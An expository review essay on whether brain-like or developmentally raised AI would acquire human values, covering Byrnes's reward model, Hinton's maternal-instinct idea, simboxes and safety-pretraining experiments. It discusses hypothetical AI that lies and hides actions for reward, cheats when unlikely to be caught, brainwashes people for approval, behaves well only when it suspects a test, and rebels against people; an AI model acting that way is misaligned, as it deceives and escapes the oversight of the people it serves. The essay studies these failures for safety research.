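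Verifying that an AI is safe requires a correct specification and a good world model, and verification does not supply either. For a medical pump, doctors can provide most of this information. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding a programme on guaranteed safety in 2024. Electricity grids are among the settings that suit the approach, since engineers already have good equations for them. No one has produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI acting freely in the world. An AGI that ran a company or advised a government would affect the world mostly through how people responded to it, so its verifier would need a mathematical model of those people. Its specification would also have to define harm. If that definition included suffering, it would have to identify which physical processes involve suffering, in animals and perhaps in machines, which would require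 a better understanding of brains than anyone has now.

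## Would a brain-like AI have human motives?

Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI last partly because he thought a partial copy of the brain would probably lack human values. Whether he was right depends on where people's motives come from. If kindness grows out of intelligence, a machine that learns as people do should end up about as kind as they are. But if it comes from a separate part of the brain, engineers could copy the intelligence without that part and produce a machine that understood people very well but didn't care about them. Byrnes takes the second view and has worked out its consequences for AI in unusual detail.

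### Byrnes's model of the brain

In Byrnes's model, a large part of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. It gets its rewards from the small Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. To see how the two work together in an ordinary decision, suppose a woman is reading on the sofa and has not eaten since breakfast.

1. Her cortex holds a model of the world, which it has built by predicting what she will see, hear and feel next and correcting its mistakes. It uses this model to come up with a thought, such as going to the kitchen to make toast.
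2. Other learned circuits assess the thought. They predict from experience what would follow if she acted on it: a salty taste, a fuller stomach, a minute or two of cold feet.
3. The Steering Subsystem has no idea what toast is, but it receives these predictions and also has direct information about her body, including that she is short of food. It puts the two together and sends back a verdict. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and she gets up. If it is bad, the thought fades and her cortex comes up with another.
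4. When she eats, the Steering Subsystem responds to the actual food. Any gap between the reward that the circuits predicted and the reward that arrived changes their future predictions, much as in temporal difference learning. If the bread was stale, toast will appeal to her less tomorrow.

Planning is the same process applied to a longer chain of imagined events. She can picture the exams and night shifts of a career in medicine and feel drawn to it or put off by it years before any of it happens.

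In this model, all human desires come directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem, including the ones people are proud of. Byrnes says an AI safety funder once told him confidently that friendship and justice come from reason alone. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives several arguments against this view. Learning algorithms of the relevant kind do not develop social motives out of nowhere, as MuZero with a reward of zero shows. Neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting and sociability, and Byrnes expects the same of people. A cortex without the Steering Subsystem could learn only what is the case, and according to a principle of David Hume's, nobody can derive what ought to be from that alone.

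The rodent cells are the best of this evidence, although a mouse tending its pups is very different from a person who wants justice for strangers. Philosophers still argue about Hume's principle, as Byrnes admits. But AI safety researchers widely accept the conclusion he needs, that good goals will not appear by themselves as a system gets smarter. *AGI Safety Literature Review* draws it from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

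### The same learner with different rewards

A simplified formula shows why the reward function matters so much. When a system of this kind considers a plan, it values it at roughly

*V*(plan) = Σ *P*(outcome | plan) × *R*(outcome),

which means that it multiplies the probability of each outcome by the reward for that outcome and adds up the results. Learning supplies the probabilities *P*. The programmers supply *R*.

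Suppose two household robots have identical learning algorithms and experience, and a baby is crying. Both robots predict that comforting the baby will take ten minutes and calm it, and that shutting the nursery door will take a second and leave it crying where nobody can hear. Each robot loses 5 points for the effort of comforting and none for shutting the door. The first robot's programmers set a reward of 10 points for a calm baby, so comforting scores 5 and shutting the door scores 0. The second robot's programmers set a reward of 10 points for silence, so comforting still scores 5, but shutting the door scores 10.

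The second robot doesn't consider the baby's distress, though it has no ill will toward the baby. A more intelligent version would only find quicker ways to get silence. This is what Byrnes means when he says that a brain-like AGI with the wrong reward function would be callously indifferent to whether people live or die. He expects this indifference by default. His planning starts from a scenario in which researchers have built a brain-like AGI and found that, to get its reward, it lies and hides what it has done.

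A brain-like AI that learned as humans do would have human motives only if someone also built in the sources of those motives.

### Objections to learning from scratch

Many scientists think Byrnes's division of the brain is wrong. Besides Pinker and Cosmides, he lists John Tooby, another evolutionary psychologist, and Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models thought as a kind of probabilistic program, among those who would probably reject a cortex that learns from scratch. Such critics point to how much animals and babies can do early on. A foal stands within an hour or two of birth, and newborn babies turn towards patterns that resemble faces. At a few months old, babies look longer at a scene in which one solid object seems to pass through another, as if they already expected otherwise. The same abilities also settle in roughly the same places in nearly everyone's cortex, which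 suggests that the layout is set in advance.

Byrnes can answer some of this without giving up the hypothesis. Circuits outside the cortex could control the foal's legs and the newborn's gaze. O'Reilly, one of the neuroscientists behind the 2017 paper on anthropomorphic reasoning, also thinks the cortex learns from scratch. He cites a 1991 proposal by John Morton and Mark Johnson that a primitive system beneath the cortex points a newborn's eyes at faces, which gives the cortex the examples it needs to learn to tell people apart. The regular layout of the cortex could come from its wiring, since a region that receives signals from the eyes will learn to see. The experiments with solid objects are harder to dismiss, because it is not obvious that babies can learn enough by then from a few months of mostly sleeping and feeding.

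The prediction that a brain-like AI could be callous hardly depends on which side is right. If evolution did equip the cortex with special machinery for social life, programmers who copied only its learning algorithm and started it with random settings would not copy that machinery, so their AI would be even less like a person than Byrnes expects. But the dispute matters a great deal for the remedy. If Byrnes is right, programmers might recover much of human decency by writing a modest number of drives. Otherwise, they would also have to reproduce an unknown amount of evolved structure in the cortex, which would bring the project closer to whole brain emulation.

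### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes's remedy starts from a puzzle in his own model. The Steering Subsystem contains no information about what toast is or who a person's friends are, so it is unclear how it can reward a man for making his friend Zoe happy.

He proposes that thinking about someone's feelings briefly and faintly reproduces them. When the man imagines Zoe in pain, his brain produces a weak version of the signals that accompany his own pain, which the Steering Subsystem can detect. Inborn detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch help it register that another person is involved. It can then issue a reward or penalty based on what Zoe seems to feel. Byrnes published this as a sketch in 2024, and nobody has yet traced the whole circuit in a brain.

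*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) derives four social rewards from it. The rewards differ in whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person's feelings are about the agent.

| | The other person feels pleasure or pain | The other person is thinking about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: the agent wants them to be happy | Approval reward: the agent wants them to like and admire it |
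| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: the agent wants them to suffer | Provocation reward: the agent wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes would leave both kinds of spite out of an AGI, perhaps simply by fixing its friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". An AI without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But he thinks that if people understand each other's feelings by faintly reproducing them, an AI that lacked a human emotion might misread people who had it. It might therefore need a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

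An example with invented numbers shows what sympathy reward would do and how it could fail. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating a friend, who would lose 40. Its total reward is its own gain plus the friend's gain or loss, multiplied by a sympathy weight *w*. If *w* is 0.3, cheating is worth

10 − 0.3 × 40 = 10 − 12 = −2,

and the agent refrains, since not cheating is worth 0. Any weight above 0.25 is enough. If *w* is 0, cheating is worth 10 and the agent cheats. It also cheats if *w* is 0.3 but it does not register the friend as a being that feels, because then the friend's loss never enters the sum. Partial doubt is enough to change the result. If the agent counts the friend's feelings at 60% of their full value because it isn't sure they are real, cheating is worth 10 − 7.2 = 2.8.

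If the agent's sympathy responds to smiles and thanks, the agent might find a third option, which is to cheat, hide the loss and tell the friend some made-up good news. If the friend then seems better off by 5, the total is 10 + 1.5 = 11.5, which is more than the agent would get from honest dealing or open cheating.

To prevent this, Byrnes wants the reward to depend on what the AGI believes about a person's feelings, not on how the person looks. An agent that knows it has ruined its friend would then get no reward for the friend's smile. But a belief is a pattern in a huge learned model, and the programmers' code has to find it. Byrnes considers three ways to do that. The AGI could have humanlike emotions of its own and learn from them to recognise other people's, as he thinks happens in the brain. It could instead watch many videos of people and form concepts of their emotions, which programmers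 would then locate and label. Or the programmers could write the concepts by hand. He leans towards the second approach and doubts that the third makes sense, because the hard part is capturing how "sad" connects to everything else in the world. Nobody has a full theory of human emotions, which would make all three approaches easier.

Even perfect sympathy would not be enough. An agent that cares only about how people feel should want them to feel as much pleasure as possible, whatever they say. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips. In the example, a drip that raised the friend's pleasure by 1,000 would be worth 300 to the agent, and the friend's objections would count for little. Byrnes wants people who prefer an ordinary life to be able to have one.

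Approval reward makes people want their friends to think well of them. Over time, they come to judge themselves as they imagine others would, even when they are alone. Byrnes thinks that pride, honesty, respect for other people's wishes and a sense of social norms all grow from this. These motives concern what kind of agent to be, so an agent that takes pride in respecting people will not strap them to tables, even to give them pleasure.

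### Three ways it could go wrong

Byrnes has thought at length about three possible failures and still has some doubts about them. For two of them, he sets out a debate between his own pessimistic and optimistic views.

An AGI might care about the wrong beings. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. In humans, the inborn detectors reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ about flies. Cultures may differ even more. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East until sometime between 1300 and 800 BC, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other statues.

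People also adjust whom they care about to suit themselves. Ignoring a suffering person is often more comfortable than sympathising, and Byrnes thinks this influences which one people do. In the cheating example, the agent ends up 10 points better off if it stops seeing its friend as someone who feels, because it then cheats instead of refraining. A powerful AGI would have the same incentive whenever someone's suffering was inconvenient.

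Byrnes would install detectors for human faces and speech, built with ordinary machine learning and tuned to respond to people but not animals. Animals would do well to the extent that people wanted them to, and he thinks people mostly do want that when they give up nothing for it. That is a large qualification, because people keep many animals in conditions chosen to save money. The detectors may also be as vulnerable to adversarial examples as other vision networks, and an AGI with a reason to misclassify someone would look for such errors.

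The second danger is that good conduct may depend on the chance of being caught. Suppose the agent in the example has no sympathy but would lose 30 in approval if the friend found out. If the probability of discovery is *q*, cheating is worth 10 − 30*q*. This is −5 at *q* = 0.5, so the agent behaves, but 9.7 at *q* = 0.01, so it cheats. A superintelligent AI could make *q* as small as it liked. It could also brainwash people into adoring it to get approval directly. Byrnes's pessimist concludes that approval reward restrains people only when they have comparable power and can catch and shame one another.

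The optimist replies that much of human pride does not work like that. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash either one. Byrnes examines his own honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him, which seems to support the pessimist. But he has the same reaction when the other person would not mind the lie, and he hardly cares about annoying people by disagreeing with them in public as long as he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he mostly fears failing by his own standard. In the example, this kind of pride lowers the agent's payoff whenever it cheats. If it subtracts 12, cheating is worth at most −2, however small *q* becomes.

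The pessimist points out that people who lose all social contact or have unchecked power tend to start behaving erratically, which suggests that pride needs occasional correction from outside. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee had to deal with courts, colleagues and foreign governments, which a superintelligence might not. Byrnes concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set up the system correctly.

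The least certain part of Byrnes's proposal is what that arrangement would be. He describes two ways someone might become a proud wine expert. They may have friends who admire wine experts, or they may love wine for its own sake, come to admire others who love it, and then want to be like them. Byrnes distrusts the first path as a way to make an AGI honest, because the people it admired would reward it for seeming honest, which is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to start with a dislike of feeling confused, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding and telling the truth. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and admits that it resembles him, and that nobody who knew about algorithms but had never met a human would propose anything so convoluted.

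The third danger is that long-term goals may gradually crowd out virtues. An AGI that wants as much pleasure in the world as possible, and also wants to respect social norms, could satisfy both desires by slowly changing the norms until people accepted the drips. This could happen without the AGI ever deciding to do it, just as human cultures drift a long way without anyone planning it.

Byrnes's optimist gives several replies:

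- The virtuous side of the AGI need not be short-sighted. It could notice that it was shifting people's norms, and object.
- Human cultures drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead.
- If sympathy is extremely strong, it overwhelms everything else, and if it is extremely weak, it does nothing. Some strength in between should therefore make it useful without letting it take over.
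- People have both kinds of motive, and normal people do not force others into machines that produce bliss.

The argument about strength is weaker than it looks, because as the sympathy weight rises, an agent could go straight from neglecting people to overriding them, with no safe range between. Even if there is a safe range, the optimist concedes that nobody knows where it lies, and it could move as the AGI becomes more capable. The comparison with people is better, but it covers only people with ordinary human powers. Byrnes himself concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that the problem could still occur in practice.

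These dangers stem from a dilemma about learning. Suppose a system labels acts as honest or dishonest to train the AGI. If the AGI keeps learning from those labels, it will eventually reach situations in which they no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops learning, its ideas about the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did, as in the earlier example of the agent that was supposed to make diamonds. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, but thinks designers will mostly have to accept the risks of continued learning, as human societies already do. He expects his favourite plan to fail, and thinks the others he can think of look worse.

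A commenter on the notes proposed avoiding the problem by making AIs risk-averse. The AI's ultimate goals would then matter less, because an AI that strongly prefers a small certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world will cooperate with whoever pays it. Byrnes replied with an example in which another company is about to release a dangerous superintelligence. If rebelling gives the cautious AI a 50% chance of safety, and honest advice works only when people follow it, the AI should rebel unless people are more than 50% likely to follow the advice. He doubts that people would be that likely to follow it, so caution alone would not keep the AI on their side in the situation that worries him most.

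### Mammalian values

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) starts from a wider set of drives. It divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Its account of mammalian values draws on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that mammals share, mostly in regions beneath the cortex: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each has its own anatomy. Care, for instance, involves part of the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin. The panic system produces the distress of a young animal that has lost its mother.

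Sarma and Hay distinguish anthropomorphic bias, the assumption that any AI will resemble people, from anthropomorphic design, the decision to build one that does. They expect an AI to work out what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, rather than to have human values written into it directly by programmers. The AI has to start from some assumptions, and they suggest that these should be mammalian.

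Their example is a household robot that notices how nutritious the family cat is and serves it for dinner. Some invented figures show how better assumptions would help. Suppose the robot is considering two explanations for what the family does: the cat is a companion, or the family is fattening it up. It sees someone feed the cat, which it expects with probability 0.9 if the cat is a companion and 0.6 if it is food. A robot that began by thinking the explanations equally likely now gives "companion" a probability of

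0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

A robot that knew about mammalian attachment might have started with a confidence of 0.95, which would now be about 0.97. The ignorant robot would need nine such observations to become equally confident, if each counted as separate evidence, and hungry guests might arrive before then.

Sarma and Hay also hope that shared drives lie beneath many disagreements. Two friends seem to be in conflict if one wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, but if the first really wants spice and the second noodles, they can eat Thai. A very capable AI might find similar solutions to conflicts between cultures. It might also find that some people want incompatible things, such as the same piece of land. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), repeats the three-part division and suggests that a shared emotional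 basis could inform the architecture of AI systems.

The proposal blurs the distinction between knowing about mammalian drives and having them. An AI that assumes people have these drives can use that knowledge to serve people without sharing the drives. But Sarma and Hay also describe an AI built around "a core mammalian goal structure", which suggests that it would have them. Rage and lust would be undesirable in a superintelligence, and a mammal's care goes mainly to its own young. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs he finds there. Care for strangers seems to owe much to cognition and culture, the parts of human values that Sarma and Hay would leave the AI to acquire for itself.

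Researchers also dispute whether each basic emotion has its own inherited circuit. Lisa Feldman Barrett and others think that the brain instead constructs emotions from more general ingredients. Byrnes believes that there are separate circuits for play, loneliness, love and lust, but he sees no use for them in making AI safe. He would copy two rewards from his own list rather than Panksepp's seven systems.

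### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the best-known and least detailed proposal of this kind in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts". He said that any smart AI will soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and that trying to keep it submissive would not work because it would be much cleverer than its keepers. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He said that an AI that does not parent people will replace them.

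Hinton conceded that he did not know how to do this technically, according to Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He later said that a maternal AI would protect people from AIs that did not care about them, as the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* reports.

Other researchers objected quickly. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that nobody should have to give up their dignity or agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, thought it smarter to build collaborative relationships between people and AI than to instil human values in AI. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, was more sympathetic. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he called the idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven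 AI", in which engineers hardwire a system's objectives and limits.

Li's worry has a longer history. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people who hand their work to machines could become like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse (2026), who does not discuss Hinton, thinks in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that they would lose more than their skills. Caring about things takes practice, and an assistant that settles every choice and removes every difficulty takes away the chances to practice. A good parent raises a child to become independent, and sometimes refuses what the child wants for that reason. In Hinton's picture the children never catch up with their mother, so the AI would need some other reason to let people make their own mistakes.

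Another weakness of the analogy is that babies influence their mothers by crying and smiling, but don't decide where the family lives or when they go to bed. Maternal instincts are also conditional. Mothers in many rodent species abandon or eat some of their young when food is scarce, because evolution favoured mothers who saved themselves to breed in a better season. Engineers who copied the instinct faithfully would copy such conditions too, and if they removed them, they would be designing a new drive with less guidance from nature than the term "maternal instinct" suggests.

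Hinton has been less sure that the instinct would last than that AI needs it. Zhao (2025), writing for the business news site TMTPost, reports his argument that an AI mother able to rewrite its own code would still keep its care, just as most human mothers would not switch off theirs to make life easier. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about agents that preserve their goals gives this some support, but only for agents that meet its conditions. By October 2026 Hinton was asking whether a protective instinct could survive in a system that could modify its code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

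When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his mother-child proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried it in a very small artificial world where a few simulated people get thirsty. A "child" network can bring them water, work on its own task for a reward, or replace water that someone has poisoned. A "mother" network supervises it at first and then leaves. Balogh formalized Byrnes's point about callous AI by proving that if nothing in a learner's objective or inputs depends on what happens to other people, it will learn exactly the same behaviour however its makers label harm.

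Balogh's solution is more like a conscience with a veto than an instinct. A separate part of the child network, which the child's own reward cannot alter, scores each action from 0 to 1, with lower scores for actions that lead to more harm. The child may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none reaches that. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain before a thirsty person's deadline. Handing over the water scores 0. Doing the child's own task scores 0.2, because it would leave too little time to help safely. Replacing the water scores 1, so the child has to do that.

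The veto addresses a weakness of sympathy reward. In the cheating example, the agent refrained because a gain of 10 was less than a sympathetic loss of 12, so it would have cheated for a gain of 13. A fixed penalty works only if it exceeds anything the agent could hope to gain, but a veto holds however large the gain is. In tests, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

But the child receives a ready-made description of each situation, which assigns it to one of 27 types and states whether someone needs help. In the real world, recognising who needs help is much of the problem, as Byrnes's worries about the wrong beings show. The guarantee also holds only if the veto and the network's update rules stay protected. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would keep them if it could remove them.

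## Can an AI acquire good values by being raised in stages?

Balogh's simulated mother supervises her child for a while and then leaves, roughly as human parents do. Drives help people come to behave well, but so do the years they spend as children with adults who correct them. Several researchers have proposed raising an AI in a similar way, as Turing suggested in 1950. They would start with a weak and ignorant system and teach it values as its abilities grew.

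### Proposals for raising an AI

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj proposed the most literal version in *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems*, which they presented at a workshop of the AGI-08 conference in 2008. The paper draws on Jean Piaget's work on how children's reasoning matures, Lawrence Kohlberg's on how children judge right and wrong, and Carol Gilligan's on care for others. At the pre-ethical stage, an agent shows empathy only erratically. At the conventional stage it understands fairness and rules, at the mature stage it reasons from general principles, and at the enlightened stage it examines those principles and gives up on moral certainty.

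Each stage requires a certain level of reasoning, so builders would match their lessons to what the system could understand. A system that can't yet represent another mind's beliefs might learn not to grab things, but it could not learn why lying is wrong. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, also wanted the system's principles to be logically coherent and to match its experience. If people taught a machine to be honest but lied to it, its experience would contradict the lesson. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, kept staged teaching as one of nine measures and doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI.

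In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang propose a safety plan that relies on a new system being weak at first. Because nobody can write an adult's knowledge into a program by hand, they expect any practical AGI to start out like a baby, unable to charm its keepers or hide how clever it is. They recommend that its builders limit its hardware and data, and watch for signs that it is improving itself, gathering resources or picking up harmful skills. The builders should also teach it peaceful ways to reach its goals and the value of relationships. They should let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and use what they observe to improve the design. Bieger and colleagues do not think anyone could predict the adult system's behaviour from its source code.

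They count learning to read and getting internet access among the events that could set off explosive growth, since either would give an AI access to vast amounts of knowledge. Developers of language models start with this step, training the network on much of the internet before anyone holds a conversation with it. As a result, the network is hardly ever both able to follow a lesson and too ignorant to do harm.

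In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed raising agents in "simboxes", closed virtual worlds where they could do no damage, and testing whether they treat others well. Engineers would discard the designs that failed and improve the ones that passed. He would keep these worlds technologically primitive, so that the agents knew nothing about computers and had no reason to suspect they were living in a simulation.

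LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much control an agent has over its future. When chance plays no part, it equals log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of situations the agent can bring about. Someone who can bring about eight situations has 3 bits of empowerment, which would fall to 1 if they were locked in a room where they could bring about only two. An AI that protected other people's empowerment would not need to know what they wanted, because most aims are easier to achieve with more options. It would have no reason to force heroin on anyone. However, it might obstruct a woman who wanted to enter a convent, because that would limit her options, so learning her values would be better.

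Simboxes would also let developers measure how often agents of one design misbehave, which parents cannot do with a child. If 3,000 such agents lived independent lives without betraying anyone, developers could be 95% confident that the rate of betrayal in such worlds was below about one in a thousand. But an agent in a simulated village never has the chance to copy itself or take over a power grid. The most informative test would be to let an agent conquer its world and see what it did next. A world realistic enough for that would need far more computing power and would give the agent more clues that it was in a simulation. An agent that guessed it was being tested might behave well for that reason alone.

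Minai objects that developers now train a "wild" model on enormous amounts of data and only then "civilise" it with feedback. He compares this to civilising an adult who grew up among wolves, and thinks the model is the harder case because it already has vast knowledge. In his view, the feedback adds only a thin veneer, which users can strip off with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

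In Minai's staged training, the agent would learn ethics from the beginning, and inborn traits would make it easier to teach. A child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and owners housetrain a puppy before its behaviour becomes too complex. Minai aims for a conscience so deeply embedded that the agent would find violating it intolerable. He admits it could still fail under stress or bad influence, as people's consciences do.

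The comparison with wolves is poor in one respect, because a base model (a language model straight after pretraining) learns from text that includes sermons, apologies and children's books as well as threats. It learns both civilised and savage behaviour, and developers have to make one of them dependable through later training.

### What an upbringing has to work on

What a child learns from a loving family depends partly on the child's own drives. A rock raised by the same family would learn nothing. A chess program in a robot body would gain little if it wandered the house until it found a chessboard, then played against itself for ten years, though it would be very good at chess. Children play with the playmates their family provides mostly because they want to, and that wish comes from the child.

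A better learner can fail in the same way. Imagine a network that watches the household through a camera and learns to predict what it will see and hear next. It can finish the mother's sentence when she says "How are", and it can predict when people will say they are hungry. If its builders also give it a signal that its own battery is low, it will learn to ignore that signal, because battery level does not help it predict what the family will do. It would learn that these people love one another without coming to love them itself.

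The main objection to raising an AI follows from Byrnes's division between learning and innate drives. A machine without social drives could learn from a loving family how loving families work, but that knowledge would be just as useful for exploiting one.

Twin studies give the objection some support. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Suppose genes account for a share *a* of the differences between people in some trait, and growing up in the same home for a share *c*. The correlations between twins should then be

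*r*(identical) = *a* + *c* and *r*(fraternal) = *a*/2 + *c*,

so *c* = 2*r*(fraternal) − *r*(identical). If identical twins correlate at 0.46 and fraternal twins at 0.24, the home accounts for 0.02, or 2% of the differences. Studies of adult personality often find values about that low, and some people grow up callous in kind homes. These figures compare ordinary families, however. They say little about severe neglect, and nothing about what nearly all homes provide, such as someone who talks to the child. So children probably need an upbringing, but it works on machinery they already have.

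Some researchers think that nurture matters more than nature for a capable AI. Networks with different designs tend to behave alike when they learn equally well from the same data, and reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a chatbot will say about it than studying the chatbot's weights. On this view, values are also less arbitrary than they look, because they are built out of concepts and competent minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Octopuses that built AI would first have needed factories, trade and trust among strangers, so they might have values that people would recognise.

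Supporters of this view have suggested a sort of kindergarten for language models, in which each model would learn to predict its own stream of text while exchanging messages with the others. A model that misled the others would lose their help, so models would benefit from being honest.

But an agent that cooperates because doing so is useful may stop when it no longer is. It may also communicate well without being honest, as many swindlers do. Even some who expect wisdom to follow from competence concede that an AI could become powerful enough to kill people before it became wise enough to regret it. The kindergarten also begins with models that have learned from human writing, so imitation may explain most of their human-like behaviour. Children can develop such behaviour without an example to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no shared language when new schools brought them together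 around 1980, created a sign language with its own grammar.

Each side is right about a different kind of learner. Pretraining turns text directly into behaviour, as Byrnes observed, so a language model's training text strongly shapes its character. An animal-like learner would instead experience the same lessons, and its drives would determine what it learned from them. Most of the developmental proposals allow for this. Minai asks for inborn traits, Cannell wants to improve on the brain's mechanisms for empathy, and Bieger and colleagues mention a proposed drive towards cooperation and community. Their plans therefore depend on solving the problem of social drives first, because an upbringing can't replace that work.

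### A pupil that outgrows its teachers

Parents are stronger and better informed than their children for many years. By the time the children catch up, they live among other adults of about the same ability, who can resist them. An AI pupil might overtake its teachers and keep improving. Minai thinks people may then be no more able to constrain its attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.

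Bieger and colleagues would stop before that point. This is sensible if the system grows slowly enough for its builders to notice, but it doesn't tell them how to finish teaching a system they dare not let grow. The system would also have to apply the values it learned early on to very different situations. A rule like "Don't take other children's toys" is much harder to apply to a plan for reorganising the world's farmland than to behaviour in a nursery.

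Marking the pupil's work becomes difficult too. A teacher who can't tell whether an answer is right will reward answers that look right, and a clever pupil can learn to produce those. Researchers study the problem on a small scale by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They often measure success by how much of the gap between the two the lessons close:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

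where the best possible score is what the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student it taught scores 81%, and the best possible score is 90%, the share is 21/30, or 0.7. The student can beat its teacher because it already knows a good deal and needs the lessons mainly to show it what people want.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes handing part of this work to AI. In an earlier experiment, the company had asked Claude to find good ways of using weak models to teach stronger ones. This time Claude, working on its own, trained models to improve their scores on tests for ten kinds of failure, including breaches of privacy. It succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable. AI teachers might therefore keep up with AI pupils for longer than human teachers could. But each test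 came with a way to score the answers. Nobody has a way to score how a mind far beyond ours uses its power, and the share recovered can't be calculated without one.

### Early lessons and late ones

Developers can test Minai's complaint about wild models by giving language models similar lessons early or late in training and comparing the results. Early lessons may work better in language models than in a brain-like AI, which might learn much less from the same documents.

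In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out that children usually learn about violence and injustice while supervised by adults who explain why these things are wrong. The researchers applied this idea to pretraining data. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the mildly harmful ones with explanations. A page about a postcard of a lynching, for instance, became a conversation between a child and a parent. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

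They trained a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) on different mixtures of this material. Every version then received conventional safety training, followed by brief training on school mathematics. The mathematics was unrelated to safety, but further training of any kind can weaken what a model has already learned. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version complied with after the mathematics training.

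| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Harmless pages only | 43.8% |
| Harmless pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Before the mathematics course, the main versions had all looked almost equally safe, with success rates near zero. The differences in their early training showed only afterwards, which supports Minai's description of a veneer. Sheltering the model made it less safe, presumably because it never learned to recognise a harmful request. The rewritten pages reduced the rate the most, by 10.2 percentage points compared with harmless pages alone, while the refusals reduced it by 8.5 and the moral lessons by 5.1. These figures contradict Maini and colleagues' claim that moral education produced the largest gain.

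The researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text. When the finished model wrote an answer, a program compared several possible continuations and discarded the half that seemed most likely to lead to the tag. With tags in pretraining, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics course, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in later training. The difference suggests that starting early helps, but timing may not explain all of it. The model that started early also saw far more tagged text, and its score matches that of the model with all the other improvements.

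Several of the same researchers then varied the timing. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They gave each model only harmless text at first and introduced the safety material at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

When the models wrote answers normally, those that started at 20% or 60% were the safest immediately after pretraining, and those that started at 20% were the safest after further training on mathematics. When a program used the warning tags to filter the answers, starting at the beginning was usually best. The filter depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and a model that sees the tag from the beginning has more time to learn that link. Even with the filter, models that started at 20% or 60% better resisted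 one kind of automated jailbreak.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some grasp of language and the world before it can learn from safety lessons. Goertzel and Bugaj would expect something similar. But the evidence is weak, because models that started the lessons later also had fewer of them. A start at 20% leaves 480 billion tokens of training, and a start at 60% leaves 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety material did not consistently make a model safer. That rules out the idea that more is always better, but a certain amount could still be best, and the models that started later may have happened to get it.

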